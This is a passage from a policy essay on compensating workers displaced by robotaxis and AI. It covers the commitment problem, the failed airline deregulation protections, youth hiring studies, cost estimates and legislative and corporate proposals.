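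### Promises that can be withdrawn

Workers may also reject a fair offer because they don't expect to receive the money. The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 how uncertainty can stop a reform that most people would later be glad of. In an example with 100 voters, 40 know that the reform will benefit them. The other 60 know that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, but not which ones.

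| Group | People | Without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to gain | 40 | +$1,000 | +$400 |
| Uncertain, will turn out to gain | 20 | +$1,000 | +$400 |
| Uncertain, will turn out to lose | 40 | −$1,000 | −$100 |

Without compensation, each of the 60 uncertain people expects to lose money on average:

(20 × $1,000 − 40 × $1,000) ÷ 60 = −$333

All 60 vote no and the reform fails, although 60 of the 100 people would have gained from it. Now suppose that everyone who gains will pay $600, which is enough to give each loser $900. The expected result for an uncertain person becomes positive:

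(20 × $400 − 40 × $100) ÷ 60 = $67

The reform should now pass unanimously. But once it has taken effect, the 60 winners know who they are, and they form a majority. Each would save $600 by voting to end the payments. If the uncertain people foresee this, they again expect to lose $333 and vote no. They would support the reform only if they thought the chance of being paid was better than five in six.

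This is the commitment problem, and it is worse for drivers. Like the uncertain voters in the example, they often can't tell how much they will lose, but they are also a small minority of a city's voters. Other residents could outvote them before or after the cars arrive, so drivers depend on allies such as unions and sympathetic council members, whose support may not last as long as the payments need to.

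A promise of compensation proved to be worth little to airline workers. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which ended federal control over routes and fares, included protection for employees who might lose their jobs. Workers with at least four years' service could receive monthly payments for up to six years if their airline went bankrupt or cut at least 7.5 percent of its workforce within a year. But federal officials first had to find that deregulation was the major cause, and Congress had to fund the payments in later budgets.

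Congress never funded the monthly payments for airline workers who lost their jobs because of deregulation, so no worker received one. Even with funding, it would have been hard to prove that deregulation was the major cause, because airlines cut thousands of jobs in the early 1980s during a recession, a fuel price shock and an air traffic controllers' strike.

The law also gave displaced workers a right to be hired first when other airlines had vacancies. This cost the government almost nothing, but the Labor Department didn't issue final rules until 1985, and airlines challenged the right in court. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* in 1987. By then, more than eight of the ten years in which a layoff could qualify had passed.

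The same Congress had made a similar promise in the Redwood law seven months earlier, and that programme paid thousands of workers. Unlike the Redwood law, the airline law required officials to prove the cause of job losses and a later Congress to provide the money. Given what happened to the airline workers, drivers have reason to doubt that they would be paid from a fund that a council must approve each year, as in the Washington bill.

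Politicians can weaken a programme without repealing it. Kim and Pelc, in *How Are Workers Compensated Following Trade Liberalization?*, found that fewer workers applied for TAA in districts whose representatives had spoken against it. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, which required no vote. Independent Media Institute's *Why Congress Needs to Bring Back Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2026), an opinion article that takes the steelworkers' side, describes a union local president in northern Minnesota who has been looking for training places and part-time jobs for his members himself during long layoffs at two iron mines. He is furious that Congress ended a programme that used to do this.

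Drivers would not have to rely on a promise of compensation if they were paid before the cars arrived, or if the money were put into a trust that a later council could not touch. But drivers who had already been paid could still campaign for a ban the next year, and new drivers who had received nothing could join them. No organization can promise cooperation on behalf of all drivers the way the dockworkers' union could for its members, and even that union had to strike in 1971 to get its income guarantee back.

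### What drivers have asked for

Most groups opposing robotaxis have asked for a ban, a delay or a human operator in the car. In Boston in 2025, the Teamsters and a union for app drivers supported a proposed ordinance that would have required a human safety operator in every vehicle and a study of the effects before any service began. The proposal did not focus on payments to drivers.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed in January 2026 to allow limited robotaxi services outside New York City. Companies would have had to show local support and meet safety standards, but the conditions she announced did not address drivers' income. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents taxi and app drivers, opposed the plan. Hochul withdrew it in February because it did not have enough support in the legislature. Drivers got what they wanted without having to consider what compensation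 they would accept, though a later governor can revive the proposal.

Washington is a better test because the bill there included money. The bill's failure does not show that drivers would refuse every payment, because the money would have funded training instead of cash payments, the amount fell during the talks, and nobody had the authority to accept on the drivers' behalf. Waymo's proposed fund would provide each displaced driver with only about a quarter of what a full-time driver would typically lose in one year.

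Atlanta's drivers' union has come closest to saying what compensation it would accept, with its proposed charge on each ride. At least some organized drivers, then, will discuss money. But the proposal is an opening demand, and the union has not said it would stop opposing the cars if it got the fund.

New York City taxi drivers accepted compensation in another dispute. Thousands had borrowed heavily to buy taxi licences, known as medallions, which then lost most of their value. In 2021 the city offered grants to help owners renegotiate their loans. The Taxi Workers Alliance rejected the offer because lenders could still leave drivers with debts they could not pay. Its members camped outside City Hall, and some went on hunger strike for 15 days. The protests ended when the city agreed to guarantee the reduced loans. The largest lender would cap its loans at $170,000 after a $30,000 grant.

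The guarantee turned the relief drivers had hoped for into an obligation for the city, and the drivers had an organization that could accept the deal for them. But the deal compensated the drivers for a loss that had already happened, and they did not have to agree to lose their work in return.

No drivers' organization appears to have made that trade for robotaxis so far. Massachusetts could be the first place to try it. In 2024, voters there gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionize and bargain across the industry. A union with bargaining rights could put an offer to its members and sign an agreement, which unorganized drivers cannot do. It would still need a way to make a robotaxi company pay, since the company does not employ the union's members.

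## Whether these designs could cover broad AI displacement

Robotaxis threaten only driving jobs, and only in cities where companies have permission to run them. Other AI systems write software, translate documents and answer customers' questions, and employers can usually start using them without permission. If these systems displaced people in hundreds of occupations at once, a government could not simply enlarge a scheme designed for drivers.

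### What AI has done to jobs so far

AI has not yet caused widespread job losses, but it may be making it harder for young people to get hired. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 percent.

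Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by 10 percent in the other three.

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed work. About half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed work, and firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing the ones they had, so 19 percent is not the share who lost their jobs.

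Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap narrows when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll records. But it was 15 percent in July 2025 and has widened since, long after interest rates peaked. It also appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, which a general slump in hiring would not explain.

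French records show a similar pattern. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That is about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations. But the number of young people leaving permanent jobs also fell. The study behind these figures, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI heavily and other firms.

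Statistics Canada found almost the reverse. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) gives hiring rates for workers aged 15 to 29 over two six-month periods.

| Canadian jobs | Before November 2022 | Before August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low exposure to AI | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| More vulnerable to AI substitution | 3.2% | 3.0% |

If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the second group. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, points instead to American tariffs, swings in immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic. Hiring in coding-heavy jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people.

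None of the three studies found that AI has visibly reduced total employment. Their findings differ on whether young people's prospects have worsened most in the jobs AI can do. Part of the difference may arise because the Canadian age group includes teenagers as well as new graduates, while the American study covers only full-time workers. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain. On balance, the evidence suggests that AI has had some effect on young people, though probably smaller than 19 percent.

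No scheme for displaced workers covers people who are never hired in the first place. A 23-year-old who can't find a first job has no previous wage to insure, no layoff date and no former employer to put on a list. Leibenluft distinguishes between helping people who lost a job and helping people who never had the chance to get one. Attrition protected the drivers on the Paris Métro, but when employers in many industries rely on attrition at the same time, the losses fall on people looking for their first job.

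### What compensation would cost

If older workers also began losing jobs to AI, a rough formula gives the cost of compensating them:

cost = workers displaced per year × share who claim × cost per claim

TAA paid the average wage insurance recipient about $5,600, and two years of its training and income support cost about $50,000. A bridge payment of $1,500 a month for four years costs $72,000. The shares of displaced workers who would receive each benefit are less certain. In the wage insurance study, payments averaged $2,970 across all eligible workers, which suggests that about half claimed. Fewer than four in ten of the workers TAA covered in the mid-2000s entered training, so the table uses a third. The 10 percent for bridge payments is a guess at how many displaced workers would be close enough to a pension.

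| Type of help | Share who claim | 200,000 displaced | 2 million displaced | 10 million displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | 50% | $0.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $28 billion |
| Training with income support | 33% | $3.3 billion | $33 billion | $167 billion |
| Bridge payment | 10% | $1.4 billion | $14 billion | $72 billion |
| All three | | $5.3 billion | $53 billion | $267 billion |

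US unemployment insurance pays out roughly $35 billion to $40 billion in a year without a recession. The full package would cost about a seventh of that amount for 200,000 workers, 1.4 times that amount for 2 million and seven times that amount for 10 million. Some payments would run for four years, so annual spending would reach these totals only if the same number of people lost their jobs each year.

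The smallest scenario is well within American experience, since TAA certified about 280,000 workers in fiscal year 2010. The largest is about nine times the recent rate of job loss among workers with at least three years' service. Congress spent more than $400 billion on unemployment benefits in fiscal year 2020, but it borrowed the money for an emergency that was expected to be temporary.

Training accounts for more than 60 percent of each total, so the cost depends heavily on which kinds of help are offered. Wage insurance alone for 2 million people would cost about 15 percent of ordinary unemployment spending, and under TAA it paid for itself. Hyman and colleagues warn that it might not do so in a much larger scheme, but their figures suggest that about 70 percent of the government's savings and extra tax could disappear before the scheme lost money. The margin would be smaller for people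 without TAA's unusually long unemployment benefits, because getting them back to work sooner would save the government less.

The totals also don't measure what the government could afford. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines job displacement combined with faster productivity growth, greater inequality and a larger share of income for the owners of capital. If AI displaced 10 million people a year while output boomed, the country would be richer, but a smaller share of its income would come from wages, which now provide most federal revenue.

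### Proof of cause and lists of workers

TAA's investigators struggled to decide whether imports had caused a layoff, even though they could look up import volumes. They would have even less evidence for layoffs involving AI. An insurer might cut 50 claims jobs after losing a large client, moving some work abroad and buying an AI system. Nobody outside the firm could reliably say how many of those jobs the AI system had replaced, and the managers might not know either.

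Employers' stated reasons for redundancies are not much help. The French Treasury warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that some firms blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons. Blaming new technology can sound better to investors than admitting that sales are weak.

Two bills in Congress would make employers report when AI contributes to layoffs. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from two Republican and two Democratic senators, would require employers to state in mass-layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor and to estimate the percentage of jobs lost to it, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. In June 2026, Representatives Steven Horsford, Sara Jacobs and James Moylan introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in the House. Horsford's office says it would make major companies and federal agencies disclose AI-related layoffs to the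 Labor Department.

These reports would be useful for statistics but risky as a test of eligibility. Managers would have an incentive to blame AI if doing so brought their former workers extra benefits at taxpayers' expense, and to avoid blaming it if the firm had to pay for those benefits. The Senate version of the Clarity Act, from November 2025, would also make employers report positions they left unfilled because of AI. That would help measure the effect on young people, who seem to be the main group affected so far, but it wouldn't identify anyone to compensate.

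A list of occupations would avoid these arguments, as the Redwood law's list of firms did, but it would cover too many people. About 1.1 million American workers with at least three years' service lose their jobs each year. If a fifth of them worked in the most exposed fifth of occupations, a list of those occupations would cover about 220,000 people a year even if AI displaced no one. Experienced workers in these occupations have so far done about as well as those in other occupations, so most of the payments would go to people whom AI had not harmed.

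The list would also go out of date quickly. One of the measures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and tracks which work tasks people bring to Claude. Anthropic has released several versions of the measure since March 2025. Such revisions are fine for research, but a law that relied on the measure would change who qualified with every release and give an AI company some control over eligibility.

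Trip records could settle which drivers are eligible, but legal research and customer service have no equivalent. A national scheme could use a broader trigger, such as a rise in the unemployment rate, without anyone having to show that AI caused it. But a broad trigger can miss job losses concentrated in a small group. In the American payroll data, total employment was still growing while young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI was falling.

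### Jobs to retrain for

In the scenario with 2 million displaced workers, about 670,000 people a year would enter training, more than 13 times as many as under TAA in the mid-2000s. With 10 million displaced, the number would be 3.3 million a year. Community colleges could not expand that fast. Besides funding, even the best sector-based programme needs employers with vacancies. A hospital that wants 40 technicians can't hire 4,000, and if that many people qualified, pay for the job would probably fall.

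Retraining has lately helped by moving people into occupations less exposed to AI. That approach would also fail if AI improved in many fields at once, because nobody could predict which two-year course would lead to a lasting job.

Experts at a Senate hearing in July 2026 expected AI to change people's tasks more than it causes mass unemployment, according to the office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). If they are right, people would mostly need to learn new tools in their existing jobs, and their employers would be better placed than a government programme to teach them.

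### A levy on something that can't move

Replacing workers could free enough money to compensate them. If AI eliminated 2 million jobs that paid $60,000 a year, employers would save $120 billion a year in wages, while the full package for those workers would have a one-time cost of $53 billion. But employers would spend part of the savings on the AI systems, and competition would lead them to pass much of the rest to customers through lower prices, so a government could not collect all of the savings from the firms that automated.

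Covering broad AI displacement would also require choosing what to tax. Robotaxi miles are easy to count and can't be moved to another country. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the token, the small piece of text that models process and AI companies usually charge by. Tokens make a poor tax base because models divide text in different ways, and one may use a thousand tokens on a problem that another solves with a hundred. Prices per token have also dropped quickly, so a fixed charge per token that was trivial one year could exceed the price of the service a few years later.

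Taxing AI sales as a percentage of the price would solve the problem of falling prices. Charging the tax where the customer is located, as many countries do with sales taxes, would make it harder to avoid by moving data centres abroad. But a company can download an open model and run it on its own machines, leaving no sale to tax. And when AI is one feature of an accounting program, someone has to decide how much of the subscription counts as AI.

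American employers already pay a levy that avoids these definitions. Their unemployment insurance tax generally rises after they lay people off, whatever the reason. A government could increase that tax without mentioning AI. But a firm that shrinks by not hiring pays nothing extra, and making layoffs more expensive could make employers even more reluctant to hire. General taxes on profits and investment income are a safer source for a large scheme, because they collect part of the gain from AI wherever it appears. That revenue would not be earmarked, though, so displaced workers would have to compete for it in every budget.

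### Workers with nothing to bargain with

Port employers paid dockworkers because the union could close the harbour and controlled who worked there. Only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and few of the occupations most exposed to AI are heavily unionized. A strike by customer service staff could speed up their replacement, as it could with drivers. The port agreements could still be a model for a union that represents most of the people in a trade with few outside competitors, but few workers belong to such a union.

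*Solidarity Insurance*, a proposal from the economic research institute PERI at the University of Massachusetts, aims to give workers the bargaining power they lack. It would replace the states' unemployment benefits with a national system, add a layer of benefits for AI displacement funded by taxes on AI platforms, and let worker organizations run part of the system. In several Northern European countries, unions help administer unemployment insurance, which gives people a reason to join a union. Building up membership would take years, however, so the proposal is better suited to slow displacement than to a sudden wave.

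Unions also have limited reason to represent people who have never been hired. The East Coast dockworkers' royalties went to those still working on the docks, and a deal that protected today's analysts or programmers could similarly leave the next group of graduates to bear the losses.

### Safety outside transport

The French study's most exposed occupations include typists, interpreters, translators, journalists and business analysts. Replacing these workers saves money but few if any lives. For most jobs that language models can do, safety is therefore not a reason to automate quickly, nor does it justify the workers' losses.

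Exceptions include AI systems that find cancers doctors miss, which could save many lives, and remote-controlled machines that can take miners away from falling rock. The miners receive the safety benefit themselves but lose their jobs, so their case is closer to the ports than to robotaxis. In medicine the benefit goes to patients, and regulators often have to approve the system, which gives the government a chance to attach conditions. As with Waymo, the safety claim would need evidence of error rates for both the machine and qualified people doing the same work, including any harm the usual measure leaves out.

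Displaced workers in other jobs, such as translators, can't point to a public decision like the one to open the roads to machines, which was the best reason for treating drivers differently from typists. But these jobs aren't being automated for safety, so slowing their automation would reduce output rather than lead to more deaths. That makes a delay easier to justify than it is for robotaxis. A government would find it hard to enforce a delay, though, because employers don't need a permit to use translation software.

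### What politicians and AI companies propose

The bills in Congress would mostly order studies of displacement or pay for training. The PREPARE Act would order a study to design a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program", whose name, at least, is modelled on TAA. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, introduced in July, would create a national board to support training and education in response to AI. In February, Senators Dick Durbin and Raphael Warnock and Representative Brad Schneider proposed competitive grants for pilot training projects, according to Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026).

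Durbin's bill would also add $40 million a year to federal grants for displaced workers, according to Congress.wiki's *Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act of 2026*. At TAA's tuition costs of about $10,000 a year, that would pay for 2,000 people to take a two-year course, or 800 if the grants also had to cover their income support. None of these bills appears to guarantee a payment to anyone who loses a job.

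Economists and other politicians have gone further. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes two programmes in *Resilient by Design*. The first, AI Adjustment Insurance, would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for a limited time. The second, a Digital Dividend, would pay everyone a small amount of cash from a tax on the digital sector, and the government could increase the payment if jobs became scarce across the economy. Only the insurance would require proof that AI caused the job loss, which is difficult to establish. Setting up the dividend early would give a government a way to pay people before it knew how bad the problem was.

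Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, proposed a similar dividend in April 2026 while running for Congress. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reports that payments would begin only if AI "meaningfully displaces American workers". The money would come from a tax on tokens, public shareholdings in the leading AI companies and smaller tax breaks for AI investment that leads to less work. Bores wants to legislate soon because he thinks it will be too late once jobs have gone and wealth is concentrated. The public therefore faces its own side of the commitment problem, since voters can demand a share more easily while AI companies still need their goodwill. A public shareholding would be harder to undo, because a later legislature would have to sell or seize something that people already owned.

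AI companies have also published plans. According to Gadget Review's *OpenAI's Plan to Save Your Job*, OpenAI's April 2026 plan would tax automated labour as governments tax human employees, and give every American a stake in a public fund that shares in AI profits. The plan also calls for trials of a four-day week at full pay. Wage insurance and cash payments would start automatically when displacement reached a set level and continue until the labour market recovered. An automatic start would avoid the delays that angered union members under TAA, but somebody would still have to measure how many jobs AI had displaced.

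Anthropic's framework for the United States sorts policies into tiers by the severity of the disruption. Policymakers would judge at each stage whether they needed the next tier, and the top tier covers a situation in which people can no longer rely on work for an income. This avoids spending heavily on a problem that may stay small. But it depends on officials recognizing the problem in time, and the American, French and Canadian studies show how much experts can disagree nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared.

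Both companies earn more when employers use more AI, and they have an interest in persuading the public that someone will look after the people it displaces. Their plans may still be good, but it matters who would pay. A tax on automated labour would fall first on the businesses that buy AI, whereas the shareholdings Bores proposes would take a share of the profits from the companies that sell it. A public fund that owned AI shares would also give the government, and every citizen who received a dividend, a financial reason to want those companies to grow.

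### Help for everyone, or help by cause

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for improving ordinary unemployment insurance instead of creating something new. Unemployment insurance already operates in all 50 states and responds to any kind of shock, so nobody has to predict which workers AI will affect. According to Leibenluft, President Nixon proposed a similar change in 1973, phasing out TAA and offering more generous unemployment benefits to all workers. Congress instead expanded TAA the next year.

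The cost of compensating displaced workers regardless of the cause depends on how many jobs AI displaces. Extending the full package, at about $26,700 per displaced worker, to the 1.1 million people with at least three years' service who already lose their jobs each year would cost about $29 billion a year.

| Jobs lost to AI each year | Cost if only they qualify | Cost if everyone qualifies | Ratio |
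|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $5.3 billion | $35 billion | 6.5 |
| 2 million | $53 billion | $83 billion | 1.6 |
| 10 million | $267 billion | $296 billion | 1.1 |

Testing whether AI caused each job loss saves a lot of money when AI displacement is rare. If AI displaced 10 million workers, the test would save about 10 percent, before the cost of running it, and it would delay payments and refuse people who should have qualified. The extra money spent on a universal scheme would help people who had suffered the same loss for other reasons, as President Carter wanted when he objected to the Redwood benefits.

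Universal payments can be too small to help much, however. Dividing $53 billion among about 270 million American adults would give each about $200 a year, while dividing it among 2 million displaced workers would give each the full $26,700. Replacing lost wages through a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be very expensive. Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost more than $3 trillion a year. Elon Musk has called for a "universal high income" and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports a similar idea, but Semafor notes that critics object to the cost and point to disappointing results from some trials.

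Marinescu makes a more practical argument for basic income. Unemployment insurance depends on a record of previous work, she told Fortune (2026), so it does not cover people who have been out of work for a long time or have had few jobs. It would also exclude the graduates whom employers have stopped hiring and, usually, self-employed drivers. A small universal payment would reach them, but it would be far less than the salary they had expected.

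Leibenluft accepts that better unemployment insurance would reduce the need for special programmes but doubts that it would eliminate that need, because losing an established job does a particular kind of harm. Evidence from the 1920s and 1930s, when American telephone companies replaced their operators with automatic switches, supports him. Young women who would once have become operators found other work, but James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, whose research The Argument cites, found that existing operators were more likely ten years later to have left work or to be in lower-paid jobs. If AI follows the same course, today's graduates may eventually find other careers, and the largest losses will come later, when employers begin to dismiss people in their forties and fifties.

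Wage insurance for every displaced worker would direct the most money to the people who lose the most, whatever the cause, because the payment depends on how far a person's wage has fallen. The necessary records already exist for employees, and economists have proposed broad versions since the 1980s. People with no previous wage, such as new graduates, could receive half the gap between their earnings and a fixed benchmark, as in Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project. A national government would also keep the extra tax revenue from people returning to work sooner, whereas a city would lose most of it.

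Wage insurance pays only people who find another job. If AI left millions of people unable to find work at any wage, a government would have to rely on longer unemployment benefits, earlier pensions or a dividend large enough to live on.
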